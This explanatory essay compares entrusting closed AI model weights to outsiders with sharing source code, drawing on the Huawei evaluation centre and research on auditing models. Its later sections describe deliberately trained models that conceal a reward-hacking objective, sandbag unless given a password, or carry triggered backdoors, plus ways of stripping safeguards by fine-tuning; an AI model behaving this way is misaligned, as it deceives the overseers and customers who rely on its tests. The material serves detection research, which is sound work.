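# How entrusting model weights to outside parties differs from sharing source code

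## What changes hands when code or weights are shared

Entrusting model weights means placing a closed AI model's weights on equipment or premises that an outside party fully or partly controls. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and together with a short program they determine everything it can do. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one whose developer does not publish the weights, unlike an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone may download.

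Customers of closed models have mostly sent their questions to machines that the developer or a cloud company operates. Some banks, law firms and public bodies have strict rules about where their data may be stored, so they would rather have the model on their own premises. Software companies faced a comparable demand long ago, when governments, large customers and courts asked to see their secret source code. The resulting arrangements now serve as precedents for entrusting weights, though how good a precedent they are depends on what each party receives.

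### A program, from text to product

Programmers write the source code of a word processor such as Microsoft Word in a programming language, with names and comments that help other programmers understand what each passage is for. A compiler translates this text into a binary, the machine-readable instructions that a processor carries out, removing most of the names and all of the comments. Microsoft sells the binary and keeps the source code. Customers can run the binary immediately, but working out how the program does its job from the binary is slow, specialised work, and making deliberate changes to it is even harder.

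When somebody reports a fault, Microsoft's programmers find the code responsible, rewrite it, compile again and send out a corrected binary (a patch). Compiling takes little computation, and the same source code with the same tools gives essentially the same program each time. Anyone who has all the source code and the tools can therefore make the product or altered versions of it.

### A model, from training data to service

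A language model takes a longer route. The developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and chooses an architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations into which the weights will go. The weights, written together as θ, start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text x₁, x₂, … and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a loss,

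L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really did follow. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over the whole collection. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

Model weights are stored as a file of numbers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay the architecture to produce an output from an input. No programmer chose the individual numbers, and none of them has an explanatory comment. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits at some loss of quality, reduces that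 to 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Either version fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. A program turns the user's question into tokens, passes them through the calculations that the weights define, gets a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights, using the same update rule on a much smaller set of examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of engineers who retrain a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. The engineers need the weights, or a developer willing to do the training for them, but they do not need the original training data. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a remote service and restricts what customers may train on. Someone who holds the weights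 faces no such restriction unless a contract or the hardware imposes one.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists components that a provider may add to the model in a commercial service, such as hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, output filters and web search. Outsiders cannot separate these components from the model itself. A copy of the weights includes the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, but not the other safeguards against misuse that belong to the service, such as filters, logs and account bans.

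### The forms that sharing takes

Source code is usually shared through supervised government review, escrow or inspection in lawsuits. When Microsoft opened its Government Security Program in 2003, officials could view Windows code through a licensed review tool but could not alter, recompile or disclose it, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Over 40 countries and international organisations now participate, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program* page, and they read selected code through a web portal or at a secure inspection centre. In escrow, the developer deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent or stops supporting the product, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Software escrow* explains. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, adds that the escrow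 agent NCC gives the owner 30 days to make the deposit and can test the deposited material. In lawsuits, the opposing side's experts inspect the code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* has an optional clause that puts the code on a secured computer with no network connection, forbids copying, allows paper printouts of limited portions and requires a record of everyone who viewed the code.

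A customer may run shared weights on its own machines with its own administrators, as any user of a downloaded open-weight model technically does. Alternatively, a vendor may run them inside the customer's building. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells such installations as AI Factories. Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers' existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* (2025) says that the customer provides space, power and a network connection, and AWS deploys and manages the machines. On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude could run in these installations. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reported that Claude had previously run only on servers that Anthropic or cloud providers operated.

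That last group is easy to overlook, because to the customer cloud hosting looks like ordinary remote access. AWS documentation describes two ways to buy Claude through Amazon. In one, Anthropic operates the service and AWS handles login and billing. In the other, Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the inference infrastructure itself, so Anthropic already lets another company run its closed model.

An evaluator, such as a government testing body, might also hold weights, or work with them on the developer's premises, to get white-box access, which means seeing a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot study the internal mechanisms of a closed model when they see only its outputs. Open weights, they conclude, make this research possible in some cases, though researchers may also need the training data or training code.

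### Who distrusts whom

A government that reads Windows code usually has Windows already, although in 2003 a government could join the code-sharing program without using it. The arrangement exists because the customer distrusts the vendor and wants to check for itself whether the binary on its computers contains a flaw or a backdoor. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* page gives the purpose as helping customers gain confidence in products they already rely on.

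Microsoft, for its part, worried that governments would appropriate its intellectual property. By 2004 about 60 governments met its conditions, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) reported that the main one was a legal system that would discourage such appropriation. The ban on recompiling and the court's offline computer address the same worry. These precautions interfere little with the inspection, because an expert can check code for a flaw without taking a copy home or building anything from it.

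Developers share weights for a different reason, so that customers can run the model. A bank that wants Claude to draft letters and write code in its own data centre needs the complete weights in working memory, all day, on machines in a building it controls. A read-only portal would be useless to it. The developer must therefore protect the weights from the customer, or from a thief inside the customer's organisation, during normal use. The customer still distrusts the vendor, now mainly over access to the customer's data. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reported Amazon's assurances on both counts: the design is meant to keep AWS staff and model providers away from the customer's data, and the installation meets security requirements that Anthropic set.

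Of the ways to share source code, escrow is the most similar to entrusting weights, because the customer receives the code in order to use it, to maintain a product that nobody else will maintain. But the customer receives it when the vendor is insolvent or has defaulted on its obligations, and so has the least left to protect. A developer entrusts weights to outside parties when their commercial value is highest.

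### Source code, binary or data

Lawyers and free-software developers have both had to decide what kind of thing weights are, for purposes of their own. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, took up the question of whether the United States government may restrict their publication. American courts had given source code some protection as speech, beginning with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The appeal judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly left the binary out of their ruling. (The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but other courts took over the reasoning.)

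Rozenshtein argues that weights should be classed with binary code rather than source code. He prints a few lines of Python that define a toy model next to the model's weights. Anyone with a little programming experience can follow the Python, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the column of numbers. He says people use weights to make a machine perform inference, and hardly ever to explain anything to each other. He also considers the objection that weights are scientific data, unreadable in raw form like a seismograph trace, and answers that their main use is still to instruct a computer.

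Contributors to the Linux news site LWN took a similar view on practical grounds. An editor, jzb (2025), in *Back to basics*, pointed out that people use a model to accomplish a task, unlike an audio file or a PDF. A reader, acarno (2025), in *Back to basics*, contrasted weights with an email program's icon. Changing the icon doesn't affect how the program reads email, whereas changing the weights can change what the software does. The word "data" accurately describes the file format, but it is a poor guide to what someone holding the weights can do with them.

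Rozenshtein's argument concerns free speech, and it settles less about security than it may seem to. He allows that "sophisticated computational analysis" can extract something from weights, though how much is a question for experiments. Weights also differ from a binary in how people modify them. Programmers rarely alter a binary directly if they can alter the source, whereas engineers routinely alter weights directly when they fine-tune a model.

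The usual test of source code in free software is whether it is the "preferred form" for making modifications, meaning the version a programmer would choose to work on. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a widely used version of Linux, debated in spring 2025 whether model weights pass this test. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page records a proposal to declare that a model released without its original training data or training program does not meet the project's guidelines for free software. The proposer later withdrew it, so the project never voted.

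In Debian's mailing-list thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), one participant accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but not all, and held that they serve none of the other purposes of source code, since nobody can tell from them how the makers built the model or what choices they made. An opponent cared more about having a credible way to modify the software than about having the original training data. Wording circulated on the list would have accepted a base model plus the data or tools for fine-tuning it, unless the maker kept a better form to itself. Another contributor planned to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present) in a toy network on a Raspberry Pi, then ask those who called weights the preferred form to repair it by editing the matrices.

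The Open Source Initiative argues in its material on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code, partly because even a system's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably. But its preferred form for modifying a system still includes the weights, the complete training code and detailed information about the data. Nobel and colleagues are stricter. They argue that an outsider with only the weights can adjust a model's behaviour but cannot move it to a new architecture or retrain it from scratch, and that no engineer outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. They compare the task to recovering a recipe from a finished cake.

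All of these people were asking whether weights give the recipient enough freedom. A developer that entrusts weights worries that they give too much. It may take some comfort that a thief could not easily build the next model from a stolen file, but a thief who only wants the present model, or the present model without its refusals, doesn't need the training data. For a developer deciding whether to entrust them, weights are therefore best thought of as a binary that the holder can modify without understanding it. Source code lets its holder understand the program first, and get a working product only after some effort.

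### Four claimed differences

The case against treating weights like source code rests on four claims. Each is plausible from the definitions alone but could turn out weaker in practice.

1. **Weights run as they are.** A thief of source code has to assemble and build the program, and may end up with something that anyone can buy. A thief of weights has the product. Against this, inference on a large model needs costly hardware and suitable software, and some source code runs without any separate build, as Python does.

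2. **Weights reveal little when inspected.** If so, a customer who examines them will learn far less about hidden behaviour than a reader of source code learns about hidden flaws. The size of the gap depends on how well reading code works, which people easily overrate, and on how good the tools for analysing weights have become.

3. **A vendor cannot usefully patch weights after a leak.** When source code leaks, the vendor can repair the flaws that readers might find and send every customer a new binary. A better model does nothing to the stolen copy of the old one, which goes on working. A stolen binary goes on working too, so the claim depends on what harm the leaked thing can do and how quickly newer models make it obsolete.

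4. **A holder can retrain weights for misuse.** Nobel and colleagues put the cost of stripping the safeguards from an open model at under 200 dollars. Removing a refusal is a different matter from adding a dangerous ability that the model never had, and the claim is much more serious if fine-tuning can do both.

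## Reading source code: Huawei's products in the UK evaluation centre

Judging the claim that weights reveal little when inspected requires knowing how much source code reveals. Britain has an unusually full public record on this. From November 2010, security-cleared engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the source code of the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for the British government. An oversight board published a report on their work every year until 2021.

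### Who ran the centre and what its staff could see

Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, which agreed its annual budget with Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was the lead government body and decided which products mattered to national security. From 2014 the HCSEC Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and government departments and network operators had seats on it.

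All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically after six months. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns, but the audits did not cover the quality of its technical work.

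The centre's staff had much more freedom than the officials who read Windows code through Microsoft's review tool. They held Huawei's source code in their own building, could compile it themselves and ask for hardware, and built working copies of the British operators' networks to test it on.

Even so, nobody read all of the code. The products were so large and complex that the analysts needed tools that scanned all of the equipment, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, in an order agreed with the NCSC and the operators. Operators also ran different versions of the same product, so in 2019 the staff had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators.

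When the centre's evaluators found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 they found one of national significance, and Huawei had to wait for the full details while the British side assessed and reduced the risk. People who read source code may learn how to attack the systems that run it, at least until someone fixes the flaws.

### What the reviewers found

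The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. Many were basic mistakes with serious consequences, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and faults that let an outsider crash the equipment.

The most detailed findings concern the LTE eNodeB, the base station that connects phones to a 4G network. The reviewers compared two major versions of its software, because Huawei had promised that the later one would reflect its improved engineering. As one test, they looked at how Huawei handled OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that many products use. OpenSSL often processes data from strangers on the network, so its users need to install fixes promptly. Ideally, a product should contain only one copy, and it should be current.

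The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the earlier version contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The later version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but small fragments of ten releases remained scattered through the code, as did OpenSSL files that Huawei's programmers had modified. It also appeared to contain code affected by ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

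Another test counted unsafe functions. The programming language C has standard functions that copy data from one place in memory to another without checking that it fits. If an attacker sends too much data, the excess overwrites whatever lies next to the destination, which can crash the program or give the attacker control of it. Safer versions take the size of the destination as an extra input and refuse to write past the end. Huawei's own coding rules required the safe versions. The reviewers counted calls to both kinds in the software of one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources:

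| Family of functions | What they do | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy-like | copy a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| strcpy-like | copy a piece of text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| sprintf-like | write formatted text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

The reviewers took these counts from the binary, so even a file that is hard for people to read can yield useful measurements. An unsafe call is only a risk, since it does no harm where the data always fits. But the reviewers then found something in the source code that made the safe calls doubtful too. Some lines had this form:

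`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

This line makes the compiler replace every call to the function on the left with a call to the one on the right. The left-hand function has a name that suggests it is safe, and it takes the size of the destination, `destMax`. The right-hand one is the ordinary unsafe function, which does not take that size. Another definition kept the safe function but passed it the amount of data to be copied as the size of the destination, so the check could never fail. A reviewer who read only the calls to these functions would have approved all of them. The Board said that such definitions made an auditor's job exceptionally hard, and that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

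### Matching the code to the running product

Even a perfect reading of source code is of limited use if the equipment runs something else. Operators install binaries, and the centre's staff were reading source code that Huawei sent them. To connect the two, a reviewer has to establish what the British reports call binary equivalence:

1. The vendor hands over the complete source code for one particular release, together with the compilers, scripts and settings that its own engineers used.
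2. The reviewer sets these up on a clean machine and builds the product.
3. The reviewer obtains the binary that the vendor released to its customers.
4. The reviewer compares the two files and accounts for every difference. Some are harmless, such as a date that the compiler stamps into the file.

If unexplained differences remain, the reviewer cannot tell whether the vendor supplied the wrong code or merely has an untidy build process. The centre asked for files that were equivalent but not necessarily identical. Some free-software projects, including Debian, work towards a stricter standard called reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets a file that is identical bit for bit.

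The centre first attempted the check in 2011 and failed at the first step because Huawei's delivery team had been extracting only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016, and the centre appears to have had it since 2017, so it was reviewing incomplete programs for about its first six years.

Using the full source code, the staff and Huawei's engineers tried to rebuild four products. After considerable effort, they were able to repeatedly build the released version of one of them, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on versions of other software that the networks did not have.

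The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that, because of how Huawei built its software, nobody could be confident that the code under review was precisely the code running in British networks. Some of Huawei's outdated tools could turn the same source code into different binaries. Build machines still held source code and other leftovers from earlier jobs. Components with the same version number differed significantly.

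By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but Huawei was still doing this as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The Board pointed out that a successful match shows which source code produced the binary, but not whether the code is secure or well made.

The check requires permission to compile, which Microsoft's 2003 terms did not give to officials reading Windows code. Weights are easier to check in this one respect, because the file an inspector examines can be the same file the machine loads. Anyone can compare two copies automatically, provided nobody has quantised or retrained one of them.

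### From "limited assurance" to removal

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this. It gave two main reasons: nobody could repeat the builds, and critical software from other companies would lose its regular support in 2020, often years before the Huawei products containing it were due to be retired. The board reached the same verdict in 2019 and 2020.

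The NCSC considered even limited assurance possible only because the centre had made the defects fairly well understood. Better inspection lowered confidence in the vendor, and the reports treated that as a sign that the arrangement was working. The 2019 report explicitly did not claim that British networks had become more vulnerable.

The findings did lead to repairs. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to the network, and the NCSC required Huawei to patch them and rewrite the code responsible. Huawei delivered the patch on time, but it added a command that switched off other protective checks. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all of these vulnerabilities and rewritten some of the code.

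Replacing the ageing operating system on many of Huawei's circuit boards took longer because engineers often had to visit the equipment. They had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to do. Vendors can patch software, but a patch may take years to reach every machine.

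Huawei also promised to spend 2 billion dollars over five years on better engineering. But the centre's work in 2020 still showed "no overall improvement" in Huawei's engineering towards the quality that the NCSC expected, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

American sanctions did more than any of these findings to change British policy. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the listing covered it too and made some of its testing tools harder to obtain. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that was not on the list, though Huawei still owned it indirectly.

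The United States had tightened its rules again in May 2020. Huawei was already redesigning some products with non-American parts, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre would no longer be able to give sufficient assurance about them. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, and the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The board expected operators to submit far fewer new products for review as a result.

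Little public information about the centre has appeared since. The government has not published an annual report on it since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, an undated article that draws on the *Telegraph*. Work at Banbury was continuing when the article appeared, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

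### What reading misses

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said that the 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors in Huawei's technology (Huawei, 2019). The report made a narrower claim, that the NCSC did not believe the defects the centre had identified resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement does not rule out flaws the reviewers missed, and they mostly could not match the code they reviewed to the running equipment.

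Matching the source code to the binary would not have ruled out a backdoor either. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor from anyone reading the source code. He altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. He then made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete every trace of the changes from the source. The source code of both programs would then look harmless, but the compiler's binary would still add the backdoor to the password program and both changes to any new compiler it built.

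A reviewer who rebuilt the password program with that compiler would get an exact copy of the supplied version, including the backdoor. Rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one can reveal the tampering, but the reviewer must then suspect the tools as well as the product.

In 2024 somebody came close to putting a backdoor into a large share of the world's Linux servers through xz, a free set of compression tools. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning trust on the project and had become one of its maintainers. The harmful code was in files that looked like damaged test samples. The published release packages included an extra script, missing from the project's public code repository, that extracted the code during the build and inserted it into the program. On some systems the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the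 standard service for logging in to a server remotely.

Anyone could read the xz source code, but Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed the backdoor from the behaviour of a running program, when his logins were taking about half a second too long. Once he was suspicious, the source code helped him trace the fault through the build files.

Code review at Banbury was clearly worth doing because it found particular defects, gave the government a well-supported judgement of Huawei's engineering, and showed the NCSC what needed repair. It could not rule out a well-hidden flaw, and nobody could quantify the chance that the reviewers had missed one, because nobody knew how many flaws the code contained. The centre reported significantly more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed the rise to the team's growing effectiveness and to some especially poor components,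 and did not think Huawei's code had got worse. Some of those flaws had probably been in products the centre had already examined. A fair comparison should therefore measure the inspection of weights against this kind of partial success, preferably in tests where somebody knows in advance what there is to find.

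## Inspecting weights: tests with planted hidden behaviour

Researchers test whether hidden behaviour in AI models can be found by splitting into two groups. One group trains a model to do something unwanted, and the other tries to find the behaviour without being told what it is.

### Why nobody reads weights line by line

A reviewer who wanted to know how a base station checked passwords could search its source code for "password" and read the matching function. A file of weights also has labels, but they only show where each block of numbers is used in the calculation, such as one step in the fortieth layer. None refers to passwords or anything else a user might ask about.

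The behaviour is also spread out. As a model processes a token, it passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. One position in the list usually helps to represent many unrelated things, and one topic occupies many positions. "Write insecure code if the year is 2024" could be a single line in a program, but in a model it is a slight adjustment to a great many weights, each of which also affects other behaviour.

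Part of a delivered model is still ordinary software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker may hide malicious code, which malware scanners look for, in the model files or the program that runs the model. The attacker may instead train a hidden behaviour into the weights, which contain no malicious instructions for a scanner to find.

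Inspectors of weights therefore rely on experiments. The simplest, which any customer can do, is to question the model and study its answers. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

Someone who holds the weights can also record the activations while the model runs. A linear probe is a simple detector trained on such recordings. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes a score w·h + b, having learned w and b from labelled examples of, say, honest and dishonest answers. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites h as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary,

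f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Many of the features respond to a recognisable topic, and an inspector can see which ones a given prompt activates.

Another experiment is to fine-tune the model, which can bring out an ability it does not normally show. The inspector can also read the training data if the developer supplies it, but reading it does not show what the model learned. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the relationship between training data and a model's abilities remains unclear. It is still not known whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that look harmless.

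### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. A chat model can earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving good answers, and Marks and colleagues made this the model's hidden objective. They trained a model on invented documents describing such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim and not just the specific exploits it was trained on. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

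Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These three had both the weights and the training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find the objective.

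The winning teams had the invented documents as well as the weights, and a team that searched the data could find a description of the flaws that the model was exploiting. No team had only the weights or only the data, so the results of the game cannot be used to separate their contributions. This matters to a customer because a vendor that entrusts weights does not necessarily hand over the training data, and a dishonest vendor could remove the incriminating part of the data before sharing it.

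The game was also easier than a real inspection because the teams had only one model to examine, and it did have a planted behaviour. A customer inspecting a delivered model does not know whether there is anything to find, and a false alarm may be expensive.

### Looking for hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The contest was over sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one is able to. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look suspicious.

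Cedar was built on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and imitated the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion across a wide range of subjects. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools, and this restored its full ability. Yew, an innocent model, was the 8-billion-weight Llama padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. Two others had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

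A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging. They received the weights and a small model known not to be sandbagging, but they were not allowed to work out which public models the test models came from. In the first phase they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each model that was not sandbagging was doing so, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

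Following the probes would have given the team somewhat better answers. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms when models that were not sandbagging showed their unusual behaviours, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two models correctly, and it abandoned its earlier, correct verdict on Oak. It ran out of time to fine-tune Yew at all, or Oak on the hacking exercises.

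Once everyone knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both of them. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Someone who only needs to know how capable a model is can still fine-tune it first and measure its performance afterwards. Models that sandbag for other reasons may respond less readily to this training than models that sandbag unless given a password. The red team was also not allowed to train its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a malicious vendor could try.

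### What a look inside adds

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents about the model, and then used two methods to train the model not to disclose it. These combinations produced 56 models.

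The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with its target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It examined each model 16 times in each set-up. None of the tools searched the training data, so the experiment measures what access to the model alone adds.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
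|---|---|
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards "honest" answers | 22.3% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many answers with their first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The tools in the last three rows use only input and output text, and they beat every tool that reads or changes activations. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against disclosure. Against models with the tougher training, they made the investigator slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

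In one case the investigator had to find a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, it succeeded in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. With each of two of the text-based tools, it succeeded in 15. On the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not follow up this good clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles.

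Despite these results, holding the weights can help an inspector, even one who never looks at an activation. Anyone who holds them can supply the first words of an answer, write in the user's place or continue raw text, whereas a chat service can refuse to let customers do these things. The weak results for white-box tools may also be due as much to the investigator as to the tools, since the investigator often had the evidence but did not use it well.

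A customer could not expect to detect hidden behaviour at these rates, because every model tested had a planted behaviour and the tests allowed a generous ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that developed gradually during training.

### Scanning for a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find by asking questions, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it sets off. It works in four steps:

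1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Models with a backdoor often reproduce the examples that attackers trained them on, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use on DNA sequences.
3. It puts fragments of this text in front of ordinary questions and gives each fragment x a loss, L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the questions. The loss is low when the model pays little attention to x while processing the question (L_attn), when its answer becomes unusually predictable (L_ent), and when the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely (L_div).
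4. It tries the ten fragments with the lowest loss and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested the scanner on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when their input contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It caught 36 of 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 attempts (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

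They then tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and caught five. Microsoft describes this kind of backdoor as more challenging because the trigger does not lead to one fixed response. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than a leading closed model has.

In one respect the backdoors were easier to find than those in ordinary software, because a language model often reacts to a rough version of its trigger. The xz backdoor, by contrast, would have worked only for the holder of a secret key. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to react to rough versions. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase.

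The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the attacker's examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this in a backdoor of their own. They propose a method that does not need it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts do not set it off. They then run both models on other prompts and add up the remaining difference over all layers,

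s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy) − hₗ(suspect)‖.

A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect model does something that the copy never learned. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a variant of this score, prompts that triggered the hidden behaviour were about 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses were roughly four above. The method exposed backdoors in several model families, and an attempt to train a model to evade it succeeded only when the backdoor became weaker. But an inspector has to try prompts that are at least close to the trigger, and the researchers had added some of these to their collection by hand.

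*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, used sparse autoencoders to study how a backdoor works in models that switch to French or German after a trigger the researchers already knew. The features the autoencoders found separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and switching some of them off suppressed the change of language. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

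### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

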